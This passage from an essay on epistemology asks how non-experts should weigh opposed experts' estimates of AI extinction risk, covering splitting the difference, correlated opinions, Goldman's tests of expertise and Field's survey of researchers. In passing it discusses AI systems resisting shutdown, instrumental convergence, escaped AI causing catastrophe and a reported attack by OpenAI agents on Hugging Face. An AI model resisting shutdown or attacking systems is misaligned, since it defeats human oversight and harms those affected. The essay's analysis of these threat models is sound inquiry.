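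Kelly also objects that the equal weight view throws away evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 1%, and one expert says 1% while the other says 41%. Splitting the difference puts both at 21%, and it would have done the same if the evidence had supported 41%. On the equal weight view, the quality of the experts' reasoning no longer matters once they have announced their numbers. On Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, the original evidence still counts alongside the opinions, so the expert who read it correctly may be justified in staying closer to 1%.

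Christensen had already answered a similar argument from an earlier paper of Kelly's by pointing out that people who have reasoned correctly often can't tell that they have. A doctor might work out a dosage and then learn that she had earlier taken a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such calculations. She should have somebody check the dosage even if she is one of the 1% who don't. Likewise, an ordinary diner who finds that 17 expert calculators all disagree with him should lose confidence in his answer, even if it is correct.

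Christensen's reply is more useful to someone outside the field. A non-expert has no correct reading of the technical evidence to rely on, so Kelly's objection gives them little reason to ignore the disagreement. But Kelly is right that the numbers are not the only evidence. A reader who can follow part of an argument and finds a clear mistake in it should count that against the conclusion, however distinguished the author.

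Critics also complain that the equal weight view would force people to give up nearly all of their convictions. In the version of this sceptical argument that *Disagreement* (2012) sets out, it is irrational to keep a belief that an acknowledged peer rejects, and acknowledged peers often reject our most cherished beliefs, so we must often suspend judgement about them. The paper's subtitle suggests that the argument is weak because good peers are hard to find.

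Elga's answer is similar. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about whether people have souls, what rights are, and how to treat certain terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of this, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable on abortion as she is herself, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to split the difference.

The AI camps resemble Ann and Beth. The camps disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether training can produce systems with dangerous goals, and how well governments will respond. Each thinks the other is wrong about so much that it can hardly count as equally reliable. Elga denies that this justifies listening only to one's allies. He still expects people to hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and to move considerably towards opponents who share much of their outlook. A reader who hasn't formed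 a view on any of the questions that divide the camps can't discount either side this way, and needs a reason from outside the dispute to trust one expert more than the other.

### The argument to moderation

The argument to moderation is the inference that the truth lies between two positions simply because somebody holds each of them. It is a fallacy because anybody can move the midpoint by making a more extreme claim.

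If one engineer says a bridge can carry 10 tonnes and another says 50, then 30 tonnes might be a sensible estimate, provided both made careful measurements of similar quality. If one of them made the number up, relying on the same estimate could get people killed. Averaging the two numbers would then be bad reasoning, though the midpoint may still be a good estimate for other reasons.

When people split the difference on AI risk, whoever picks the experts also determines the midpoint. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38% and the median AI specialist's was 3%, which gives a midpoint of about 1.7%. With the same dismissive estimate and no new information about AI, replacing the specialist with Geoffrey Irving raises the midpoint to 25%, and using Roman Yampolskiy instead raises it to 50%.

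A speaker who expects the audience to split the difference also has a motive to exaggerate. If the speaker believes the risk is 10% and an opponent says 0%, the speaker can bring the audience to 10% by claiming 20%.

If the median AI researcher's answer of 10% deserves weight, it is because many informed people gave answers near it, not because it falls between Yampolskiy's estimate and Yann LeCun's.

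### Testing the premises on AI risk

There is very little evidence that the experts in this debate are equally reliable. The two diners knew from years of shared dinners that they were equally good at dividing a bill, but no expert has a record of predicting human extinction. Not knowing which expert is better is different from having evidence that they are equally good, so a reader who starts at even odds only because they don't know should need only modest evidence to favor one expert.

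Some pairs of experts are more likely than others to have comparable evidence. The participants in the 2022 tournament exchanged reasons for months, so they had much of the same evidence. But employees of the leading companies may know about systems and internal tests that outsiders have never seen.

Christensen allows the evidence to differ. Two pollsters who question different but equally good samples should each treat the other's result as just as likely to be accurate as their own, and if one sample is slightly smaller, that poll should count for a little less. But AI experts often have evidence about different parts of the problem. Suppose that AI causes a catastrophe if companies build a certain kind of dangerous system and governments fail to stop it. An engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that companies will build it and a 50% chance that governments will then fail, which makes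 the risk 40%. A political scientist puts these chances at 20% and 10%, which makes the risk 2%. The arithmetic mean of their conclusions is 21%, but a reader who trusts the engineer about the technology and the political scientist about governments should multiply 80% by 10% to get 8%.

The requirement that nothing apart from the dispute favours either side is also doubtful. The experts' financial interests and past forecasts could give a reader reason to trust one expert more, and might favour either side.

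The alarmed view's prediction of human extinction doesn't break the tie against it, though some people find the prediction as absurd as a $450 share of a much smaller bill. We can reject that share by comparing it with the total, and we would need a check about as reliable to reject the prediction. The history of technology isn't that reliable. No technology has wiped out humanity so far, but nobody would be here to report it if one had, and no earlier technology could pursue goals of its own. The alarmed camp's favourite comparison, that humans displaced less intelligent species, isn't a reliable check either.

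The most extreme estimates are less credible because they leave so little room for error. A p(doom) of 99.9% leaves one chance in a thousand for all the ways the speaker could be wrong, including governments halting AI development. An estimate of 0.01% leaves even less room. Probabilities that low are routine for events with a long record, such as large asteroid impacts, but superhuman AI has no such record.

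### Ten people or two schools

Suppose nine members of a ten-person panel belong to one school of thought and put the risk at 50%, while the tenth, a critic, says 1%. The mean of all ten estimates is 45.1%, but counting the nine as a single estimate lowers it to 25.5%. The difference of almost 20 percentage points comes entirely from how much one thinks the nine depend on each other.

If all nine took their figure from the same book without checking it, they have given the reader one opinion nine times. If each worked through the problem alone, they have given nine. Statisticians express what lies between these cases as a correlation ρ between people's errors, where 0 means that the errors are independent and 1 means that everybody makes the same error. When n people have errors of the same typical size, their average is worth as much as the average of

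n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.8, the nine are worth only about 1.2. If the critic's errors are independent of theirs and no larger, the critic should count as one, and the weighted mean is about 28%. Even strong agreement within a school therefore adds little if its members would all have gone wrong together.

Counting every school as one person would still be too harsh. Elga concludes that if 99 of a person's peers have each assessed a question independently, their opinions should far outweigh that person's own. People who read the same argument can be partly independent, because each had a chance to find a flaw in it. Nine mathematicians who separately check a proof give better grounds for confidence than one does. The reader has to find out whether a school's members checked the argument or just repeated it.

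Both camps have this problem. Many of the alarmed know each other through effective altruism. The superforecasters tend to rely on similar methods, such as looking up how often comparable events have happened, so they could all be wrong together about an event with no precedent. But a shared background doesn't guarantee shared errors. Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun come from the same research tradition but disagree sharply about the danger.

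### Midpoints that match nobody's model

Splitting the difference can produce a forecast that no expert believes. If one expert expects superhuman AI in about 2030 and another expects it in about 2080, the midpoint is 2055, a year both may consider unlikely. A government that prepared only for 2055 would be too late if the first expert is right and decades early if the second is.

Probabilities are harder to interpret because a credence of 10% can mean two things. One reader may believe that AI is moderately dangerous, perhaps because several things would have to go wrong at once. Another may be unsure whether to follow an expert who says 20% or one who says 0.12%. If the second reader gives each expert an even chance of being the right one to follow, their credence should be about 10%, even though they think the danger is either substantial or tiny.

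New evidence affects these two readers differently. Suppose the alarmed expert gave a 60% chance that a certain warning sign would appear within a year, and the dismissive expert gave it 6%. If the sign appears, the reader who was unsure whom to trust should become about 91% confident in the alarmed expert. Even if neither expert revises their estimate, that reader's credence in a catastrophe rises from 10% to about 18%. If the sign doesn't appear, that credence falls to about 6%. A reader who had settled on 10% as a compromise would have no model for working out how far to move.

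### When the answer lies outside the range

Any form of splitting the difference produces an estimate between the two opinions, but Bayesian reasoning can produce one outside them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement points out, agreement is also evidence. It can justify more confidence than any one expert has, as on the climate panel that Dietrich and List imagine.

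*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) discusses an example of Christensen's in which a doctor is 97% confident that a dosage is correct. She then learns that an equally qualified colleague has independently worked out the same dosage and is 96% confident in it. The multiplicative rule proposed in the paper raises her confidence to more than 99.8%.

The rule treats each opinion as a report of evidence. Suppose two experts start from the same prior odds O₀, look at separate evidence, and arrive at odds of O₁ and O₂. The likelihood ratio of the first expert's evidence is then O₁ / O₀, and that of the second is O₂ / O₀. To combine them, multiply the prior odds by both ratios:

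O = O₀ × (O₁ / O₀) × (O₂ / O₀) = (O₁ × O₂) / O₀

Two independent opinions of 70% combine to about 84% if both experts started from 50%. If they started from 70%, neither found anything new, and the combined probability stays at 70%. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of friends in Southern California, where it is sunny on 80% of days. If each says there is an 80% chance of sun on Saturday, they have only repeated what everyone there already knows.

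The same calculation for the 20% and 0.12% estimates gives very different answers. The table also shows what happens if the two experts have the same evidence.

| Shared prior | Combined risk, separate evidence | Combined risk, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.27% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 23% | 1.7% |

With a prior of 50%, both experts found evidence against a catastrophe, so the combined risk is lower than either estimate. With a prior of 1%, the alarmed expert found evidence for a catastrophe and the dismissive expert found evidence against it, so the combined risk is between their estimates. With a prior of 0.1%, even the dismissive expert found slight evidence for a catastrophe, so the combined risk is higher than the alarmed expert's estimate.

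The results for separate evidence all assume that the experts' opinions are independent given the truth. That is, once we know whether AI will cause a catastrophe, learning one expert's opinion doesn't help us predict the other's. The results also assume that each expert's confidence matches the strength of their evidence, so they don't hold if either expert habitually overstates or understates it.

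Dependence between people's evidence distorts this rule's result much more than it distorts an average. If the nine people at 50% and the critic at 1% all started from 10% and had independent evidence, the combined odds would be about 3.9 million to 1 in favor of a catastrophe. If the nine shared one body of evidence, the combined risk would be about 8%. Easwaran and colleagues show how easily double counting can happen. Three people give a claim 80%, 60% and 60%, which the rule combines into 90%. But if the two people at 60% first compare notes and update on each other, and the third person then treats their new opinions as independent, the result is about 95%.

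Their remedy is to raise each person's odds to a power that reflects how much independent information that person adds. If five people together provide only as much information as three independent people, each gets a weight of 3/5. If two experts with exactly the same evidence count as one, each gets a weight of 1/2, the prior cancels out, and the result is the geometric mean of their odds. That is why the last column of the table always shows 1.7%. Since AI experts share most of their evidence, the extreme figures in the middle column are not serious estimates of the risk.

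The multiplicative rule might still help a non-expert in other disputes. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), the rule in effect adds other people's evidence to one's own, and laypeople can sometimes use it to resolve disagreements between experts. They would need to know the experts' starting probabilities and which evidence the experts have in common, but people who publish a p(doom) rarely disclose either.

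### The dispute over epistemic modesty

This doesn't settle how much readers should trust their own judgement when choosing experts, priors and weights. Two works from autumn 2017 give opposite answers.

Gregory Lewis's essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* argues that people should usually follow an idealised consensus of the relevant experts and give very little weight to which view they personally find most convincing. Lewis treats a person's judgement as one instrument among many. If the other instruments are at least as accurate, the person has no reason to favour their own, and combining many readings cancels out some of the errors. He still wants people to think for themselves, and they can report their independent impression alongside their all-things-considered view.

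In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against modesty as a general policy because some of the institutions experts work in don't reward anyone for getting the right answer. His main example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he considered far too tight. He thought its decision-makers had little to lose personally by being wrong, and he saw the improvement in Japan's economy after the policy changed as support for the critics. He advises outsiders to examine a field's incentives before deciding whether to trust its consensus, and to make frequent predictions or bets to learn where they can rely on their own judgement.

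Lewis rightly replies that deciding a whole field is untrustworthy depends on the same personal judgement that advocates of modesty say people should distrust, and that cranks make this decision all the time. Someone who wants to overrule the experts therefore needs evidence of their own reliability that other people can recognise, not just a feeling that the field is untrustworthy.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that modest people can't avoid using their own judgement either. They have to decide who counts as an expert, how far to trust each group, and what the consensus is when nobody has written it down. Cranks misuse their judgement, but that doesn't show that careful people should give up theirs. Modesty is also hard to apply to itself. The philosopher Brian Weatherson observes that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, and argues that it gives incoherent advice to anyone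 less than certain of it. A defender could exempt the view from its own advice, but would then have to explain why this disputed claim deserves special treatment.

Lewis seems right about most questions, because most people who think they have caught an entire field in an error are mistaken. On AI risk, however, a reader who follows his advice still has to choose which experts to defer to. Deferring to AI researchers suggests a figure of around 10%, while deferring to the superforecasters of 2022 suggests one below half a percent. Yudkowsky's advice doesn't favour his own side, since a dismissive reader could use it to argue that AI safety institutions reward alarm. His Bank of Japan example also offers lone dissenters less encouragement than it might appear to, because professional economists were already making the same criticism. He was choosing a side in an existing dispute between experts,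 and a reader who rejects the midpoint on AI risk has to do the same.

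## How a non-expert can compare opposed experts

Readers who have to choose between opposed experts need evidence about the experts themselves. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks what evidence a layperson could have, and many later philosophers have built on his answer. He compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror didn't see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

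Alvin Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a non-expert can use to compare experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, assessments of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their past record. He thinks the past record may be the best source. But nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so readers comparing experts on AI have to rely more on the other four.

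### Judging an argument one cannot check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a layperson can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. The claim that current training methods tend to produce systems that resist being switched off is esoteric, while the claim that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face is exoteric, at least now that several organisations have investigated it. Experts' arguments usually depend on many esoteric premises, and a layperson also can't tell how strongly the premises support the conclusion. Being able to follow an argument is therefore rarely a good enough reason to accept it.

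The way an expert argues can still be informative. If one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence and the other offers none in return, a layperson can notice this without knowing whether the rebuttals are correct. Goldman calls this pattern dialectical superiority and treats it as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more. He is much more cautious about speed and polish, because a well-coached witness can have both without knowing much.

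An exchange from October 2026 shows how this might work. The blogger Scott Alexander had challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, saying that in-person debates are confrontational and not aimed at finding the truth, and sent his arguments in an open letter instead. Alexander agreed with him about debates and replied in writing with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. A written exchange is also better for outsiders, because quick thinking matters less in writing.

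Pinker argues that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can only learn about the world through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, an early model in the same OpenAI series, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that his case depends only on this. This answers the objection about a single quantity well, because we can rank two systems without an exact scale. But it doesn't by itself answer the point about experiments, since the need to run them could slow down even a very intelligent system. Pinker returned to the dispute in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). An outsider can check whether each new round answers the previous one or only repeats an earlier claim.

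Readers are better off doing this checking themselves. The If Anyone Builds It website claims that the quality of the arguments is mostly self-evident and that some eminent scientists dismiss the danger without giving much of a counterargument. This is one side of the debate claiming to have the better arguments. The criticism may be fair to some sceptics, but it isn't fair to Pinker, who gave four arguments and invited a reply.

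### What a second opinion adds

Agreement among experts seems easier to use, because anyone can count how many experts hold each view. But Goldman argues that copied opinions add nothing to the original, and gives the example of a guru whose followers believe everything the guru believes.

He shows this with likelihood ratios. If expert X believes 80% of the true claims of some kind and 20% of the false ones, X's belief in a claim H has a likelihood ratio of 4. A reader who started at 50% should move to 80%. If expert Y then agrees with X, Y's agreement multiplies the ratio by

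P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

For a devoted follower, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio stays at 4. It also stays at 4 if Y adopts only 40% of X's opinions, as long as Y is no more likely to adopt the true ones than the false ones. If Y would accept 90% of X's true opinions but only 60% of the false ones, Y's agreement multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and the reader should move to about 86%. If Y were as accurate as X and judged independently, the reader should move to 94%.

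So whether Y would have noticed if X had been wrong matters more than how often Y agrees with X. Y could have noticed an error if Y reached the opinion separately or checked X's reasons for flaws.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should treat experts as independent until they have evidence to the contrary, which would make counting the experts on each side reasonable by default. Goldman thinks this is unsafe because people in the same field so often learn from the same third parties. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting is often a bad idea but argues that even wholly dependent opinions can add evidence, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to think followers can matter is that people choose whom to follow. If a hundred competent engineers each looked for somebody to trust on AI risk and most chose the same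 person, their choices would be some evidence that the person is reliable, even if they then repeated every word that person said.

In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares wrote in September 2026 that a "slightly weaker version" of his view had gone mainstream among AI researchers. This version holds that there is at least a 10% chance of human extinction if companies rush to build superintelligence. Soares himself thinks extinction is the most likely outcome. Someone who answers 10% supports taking the danger seriously but disagrees with him about what will probably happen, because they think survival is nine times as likely as extinction.

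Many of the people who spoke out that month were current or former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who were responding to each other, so a reader shouldn't count them as dozens of independent opinions. But they had access to systems that outsiders hadn't seen, so they could have noticed if the original warning was wrong. The reaction on the other side was no more independent. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes mostly left-leaning critics who reflexively dismissed the warnings as an attempt to scare people, and many dismissals of that kind are little more evidence than one.

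### What credentials certify

Degrees, posts and prizes are also a kind of agreement among experts, because established members of a field award them. Goldman points out that these members approve trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the claims that the members consider fundamental. A credential is therefore only as good as the field it comes from. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very doubtful despite their many credentials.

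Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that experts are open to much the same biases. This argument is too sweeping to justify ignoring AI researchers on how AI works. Goldman notes that nobody lands a spacecraft on the Moon by guessing, since there are countless ways to fail, and the same is true of building a language model. But Mizrahi's doubts do apply to forecasts of how such models will eventually affect the world, because success at building them is not much of a guide to their effects.

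The three scientists who shared the Turing Award show the limits of credentials most clearly. The If Anyone Builds It website points out that Yoshua Bengio, like Geoffrey Hinton, warns about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger. A reader can't use the award to decide which of them to believe, and a two-to-one majority among three people is weak evidence. The award does show that neither side consists only of people who don't understand the technology.

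### Who counts as an expert on AI catastrophe

Goldman defines an expert in the strong sense as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject's main questions and can use them to answer new ones. An expert in a weaker sense knows the evidence and arguments well, and knows what leading researchers make of them, but may still answer the main questions wrongly. Probably no one can show that they are an expert in the strong sense on whether AI will cause a human catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor renewed their complaint about the lack of a sound method, and that complaint applies to experts of every kind.

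There are many experts in the weaker sense, and the question also has parts on which some people know far more than others.

Machine-learning researchers know how developers build and train AI systems, and can judge whether a claimed ability or weakness is realistic. They usually don't know how an engineered virus would spread or how a power grid would recover from an attack. According to Talking Points Memo, Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, complains that most insiders who expect doom know very little about the fields where they imagine the catastrophe would start. His complaint is a good reason to ask biologists about a scenario that involves a virus, but it is weaker against the general claim that systems far more capable than people would find some way to do harm. It also applies to dismissive researchers, who are no better qualified to say that the virus is impossible.

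Safety researchers know the most about why an AI system might acquire harmful goals and about the experiments that test for such goals. But many of them entered the field because they were already worried, and people who weren't worried had less reason to study the subject. Safety researchers also disagree with one another, so asking them doesn't produce one answer.

Forecasters have the most practice at turning mixed evidence into probabilities. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) explains the method of Philip Tetlock, whose research on expert prediction led to the idea of superforecasters. Tetlock ties each forecast to something measurable, sets a deadline and waits. This works poorly for a forecast that everybody will die, because nobody would be left to check it. He is now involved in a project in which AI programs forecast AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of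 a thousand lives or a billion pounds. The project includes smaller disasters because people can check those forecasts. The programs estimate the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

How much weight those figures deserve is uncertain. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less ordinary ones, such as conditional questions about what would happen if something else happened first. Much of the AI dispute consists of conditional questions.

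Economists know how slowly businesses and governments tend to adopt new technology. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander describes AI economics as a field of smart experts who keep insisting that getting technology adopted is very hard. He partly accepts their point, but still gives a 50% chance that human-level AI would spread through society in less than ten years, and a 25% chance in less than three. Economists can't tell from past experience whether a very capable AI could speed up its own adoption. Slow adoption also offers little protection against a catastrophe that a few escaped AI systems could cause.

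Historians of technology know how earlier inventions and warnings turned out, but not which of them AI resembles. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, recalls that in 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from human carbon dioxide emissions, by her reckoning about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged. The example shows that a lack of consensus is weak evidence against a warning. But people remember Arrhenius because he was right, so his case doesn't show that early warnings are usually right.

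None of these groups has studied every step between a training run and a human catastrophe. An economist's low p(doom) may rest on a layperson's opinion about whether AI systems will obey, and a safety researcher's high one on a layperson's opinion about how governments will react. Asking each of them about the steps they know is more useful than comparing their overall estimates.

### Familiarity and concern in Field's survey

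A non-expert could choose between opposed experts more easily if one side didn't know the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some evidence that this is true of the unconcerned experts.

The survey went by email to 1,090 people who had at least a year of postgraduate work in machine learning or had published a peer-reviewed paper. About 10% replied, for a total of 111 participants. Most people on the mailing list had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Two thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

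The participants rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is generally overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

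The clusters are only tendencies. In the whole sample, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Field also asked participants how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of the participants, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all. 58% knew at most the name of scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

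In Field's survey, people who knew ideas from AI safety research were less likely to see AI as a tool. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, a machine-learning researcher who dismisses the risk is like a software developer giving opinions on cybersecurity, a comparison Field takes from Roman Yampolskiy.

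Concern may instead come first. Someone who already worries about AI has a reason to read about instrumental convergence, and someone who considers the worry silly doesn't. Similarly, people who can explain the twelve houses of a horoscope are more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that doesn't show that disbelief comes from not having studied it. Field measured familiarity and concern at the same time, so the survey can't show which came first.

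Several of Field's results fit poorly with the idea that ignorance explains the lack of concern. The strongest reported correlation between familiarity with a safety concept and a belief about AI was −0.30, between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that we can always turn AI off. Familiarity would account for only about 9% of the variation in that belief, although Field calls the relationship strong. The ten or so safety researchers, who tended to know the concepts and to be concerned, could have produced much of this correlation. Familiarity barely correlated with agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned (0.09 at most).

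A sceptic could even use the same data to argue that ignorance explains the concern. The survey also asked about Markov random fields, a specialised probability model used in machine learning. People who knew more about them were more likely to say that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, with a correlation of 0.28.

Field also asked each participant to read one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions hardly changed. This is only slight evidence against ignorance as the explanation, because people learn much less from a few minutes of reading than from studying a subject. A much better test would be to teach a full course on AI safety to randomly chosen researchers and see whether they become more worried than the rest.

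A reader can use the survey without settling this. A researcher who has never encountered the argument that AI systems might resist being switched off hasn't rejected it, so their low p(doom) isn't evidence against it. They might still have good reasons to think such systems are a long way off.

### Tests of engagement and concession

In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, a doctoral student who works on AI risk describes what would change their mind about it. The student would be most impressed by someone who clearly has relevant expertise and has clearly considered the arguments against their own position, especially if that person also disagreed with close colleagues. Another employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky would hardly affect the student's estimate.

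A non-expert can check whether a speaker has considered the other side by seeing if they can state its case in words that side would accept. Many public figures fail this test. Anyone who describes the alarmed view as the belief that robots will become conscious and hate us hasn't understood it, since the usual argument requires neither consciousness nor hatred. Describing the dismissive view as the belief that AI will never amount to much overlooks the people who expect AI to be powerful and controllable. Well-informed people can fail the test too. A commenter on the post complained that even in the discussions between Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson, the participants didn't seem to state their opponents' positions in terms the opponents had confirmed.

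A non-expert can also check whether each expert answers the other side's best argument. For dismissive experts, a good test is the argument that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Explaining how developers would detect such behaviour early might answer this, but repeating that we can switch the system off does not. For alarmed experts, a good test is Pinker's point that knowledge requires observation and experiments, which take time however intelligent a system is. They might answer it by arguing that existing data would be enough for some particular attack, but not by just saying that a superintelligence would find a way.

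The student also looks for claims that experts concede to the other side, sometimes only implicitly. The student reports being strongly influenced, when making their own estimates, by how much of the alarmed experts' case many AI risk sceptics concede. A concession is useful evidence because it goes against the speaker's general position, so it is unlikely to come from loyalty to a camp.

The clearest concession by sceptics is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, which compares a sceptical camp that estimated the risk at 0.12% with a concerned camp that estimated it at 20%. It also gives their forecasts of whether AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported well-being at some point in the next thousand years. The median sceptic said 30% and the median concerned participant said 40%, so the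 sceptics evidently don't think that advanced AI is harmless.

The 30% figure is still a smaller concession than it sounds. The question covers outcomes well short of extinction, and a 30% risk spread evenly over a thousand years is about 3.5% per century. Someone could accept that figure and, without contradiction, oppose any emergency measures now.

Marcus made another concession when commenting on Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. According to Talking Points Memo, he thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but finds Coxon's account of dangerous thinking inside two leading companies disconcerting and plausible.

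Alarmed experts have made concessions too. Cotra is very concerned about existential risk and strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about its size. Yet she was more sympathetic than most similarly concerned people to their argument that estimates of its probability are too unreliable to guide policy. She compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence so that people with different biases can agree on the rest. Hinton has given several estimates of the risk, but Harford reports that he told the BBC "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

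A reader can rely on these concessions more than on most claims in the debate. If sceptics grant that AI could do terrible harm in the long run, anyone who calls the whole idea science fiction has to explain what those sceptics got wrong. Likewise, anyone who gives the risk to three significant figures has to justify that precision if people who fear AI grant that nobody has a sound method for estimating it.

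One weakness of these tests is that they favor experts who take part in the debate. A physicist can reasonably reject a design for a perpetual-motion machine without reading it or being able to state the inventor's case, because the physicist relies on a law that people have tested for more than a century. Neither camp has such a well-tested law for AI, so experts have less excuse for ignoring the other side's arguments. But a dismissive expert isn't wrong just because they chose to work on other things instead of studying those arguments.

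The tests may also leave a reader very uncertain. The student put the chance of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years between 5% and 95%, and the chance that it then causes a permanent catastrophe between 0.1% and 95%. Multiplying the two low ends together and the two high ends together gives a range from 0.005% to about 90%, which is nearly as wide as the disagreement among the experts.

### Two outsiders in autumn 2026

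Richard Hanania and the mathematician Timothy Gowers both wrote about AI risk as outsiders in autumn 2026, and they used very different evidence.

Hanania starts with a chart of expert estimates from 2022, taken from an article by Scott Sumner, an economist and blogger whose advice on how an outsider should assess p(doom) he praises. The estimates for extinction by 2100 run from 0.1% to 100% and are spread roughly evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale. Hanania adds the AI researchers' answers from December 2024, excludes neither extreme, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

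That is too strong. If estimates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, about a third lie between 0.1% and 1%, a third between 1% and 10%, and a third above 10%. Their median is about 3% and their mean about 14%. Two thirds of the experts on such a chart would put the risk of extinction at 1% or more. In the later survey, three quarters of the researchers put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 1% or more. A 1% chance of losing everything is serious, so this is an important point of agreement, at least among the people who replied.

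Whether the experts look evenly spread also depends on the chart's scale. A logarithmic scale gives 0.1% to 0.2% as much space as 50% to 100%. On a log-odds scale, experts near certainty would be far from those at 50%.

A larger problem is that the numbers can't help a reader choose, because they don't show who has considered the opposing arguments, who copied an estimate from a colleague, or who has relevant knowledge. Two commentators, Sumner and Hanania, discuss the same chart, but on Goldman's analysis they would add to each other's evidence only if one would have noticed a mistake that the other had missed.

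In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a fellow mathematician, had founded because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He had thought much more about climate change than about AI, and he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him about AI. He took that disagreement as a reason to study the arguments, but not to adopt their estimates.

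Gowers describes debates like this one as having layers. The lowest layer contains the arguments people think of first, the next contains the common replies, the one after that contains the replies to those, and so on. He admits that until recently his own case against extinction risk had not got past the lowest layer. In January 2025, he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in which his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. The usual reply is that a program can pursue a goal effectively and do great damage along the way, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense. Nobody published the recording, and Gowers suspects this was mainly because his arguments were too basic to interest Yudkowsky.

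Gowers examines the arguments of the most alarmed writers. He read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected, partly because reviews had lowered his expectations. He notes that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position in some circles, but he doesn't adopt it, and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view. He also admits a bias in the other direction, having avoided the subject because he feared that taking it seriously would give him moral responsibilities he didn't want.

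His picture of layers is a useful test of engagement, since a speaker who has never heard the standard reply to their own argument has not studied the subject very deeply. But a reply isn't correct just because it comes later. Gowers compares dismissing AI risk for basic reasons to repeating a climate denier's long-refuted argument. The refutation in climate science usually rests on measurements, but in the AI debate it is often another argument, which an informed sceptic may also be able to answer.

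The way he found his reading is also open to challenge. Tsimerman introduced him to the subject, and another mathematician who had turned to AI safety gave him the book. The paper he first planned to write about, by Tsimerman and Andrew Critch, classifies ways AI might kill everyone. He knew the sceptical case mainly from his own early version of it, which he now considers weak. To test the book's arguments, he would need to read a critic who has studied them as closely as he has.

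## How selection and incentives shape what extreme voices say

Most readers, like Gowers, don't come across experts purely by chance, and those experts have jobs, friends and reputations that can affect what they say. A reader can correct for this by asking whether an expert who warns us about AI would still do so if the risk were low, and whether one who reassures us would still do so if it were high.

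### The likelihood ratio of a statement

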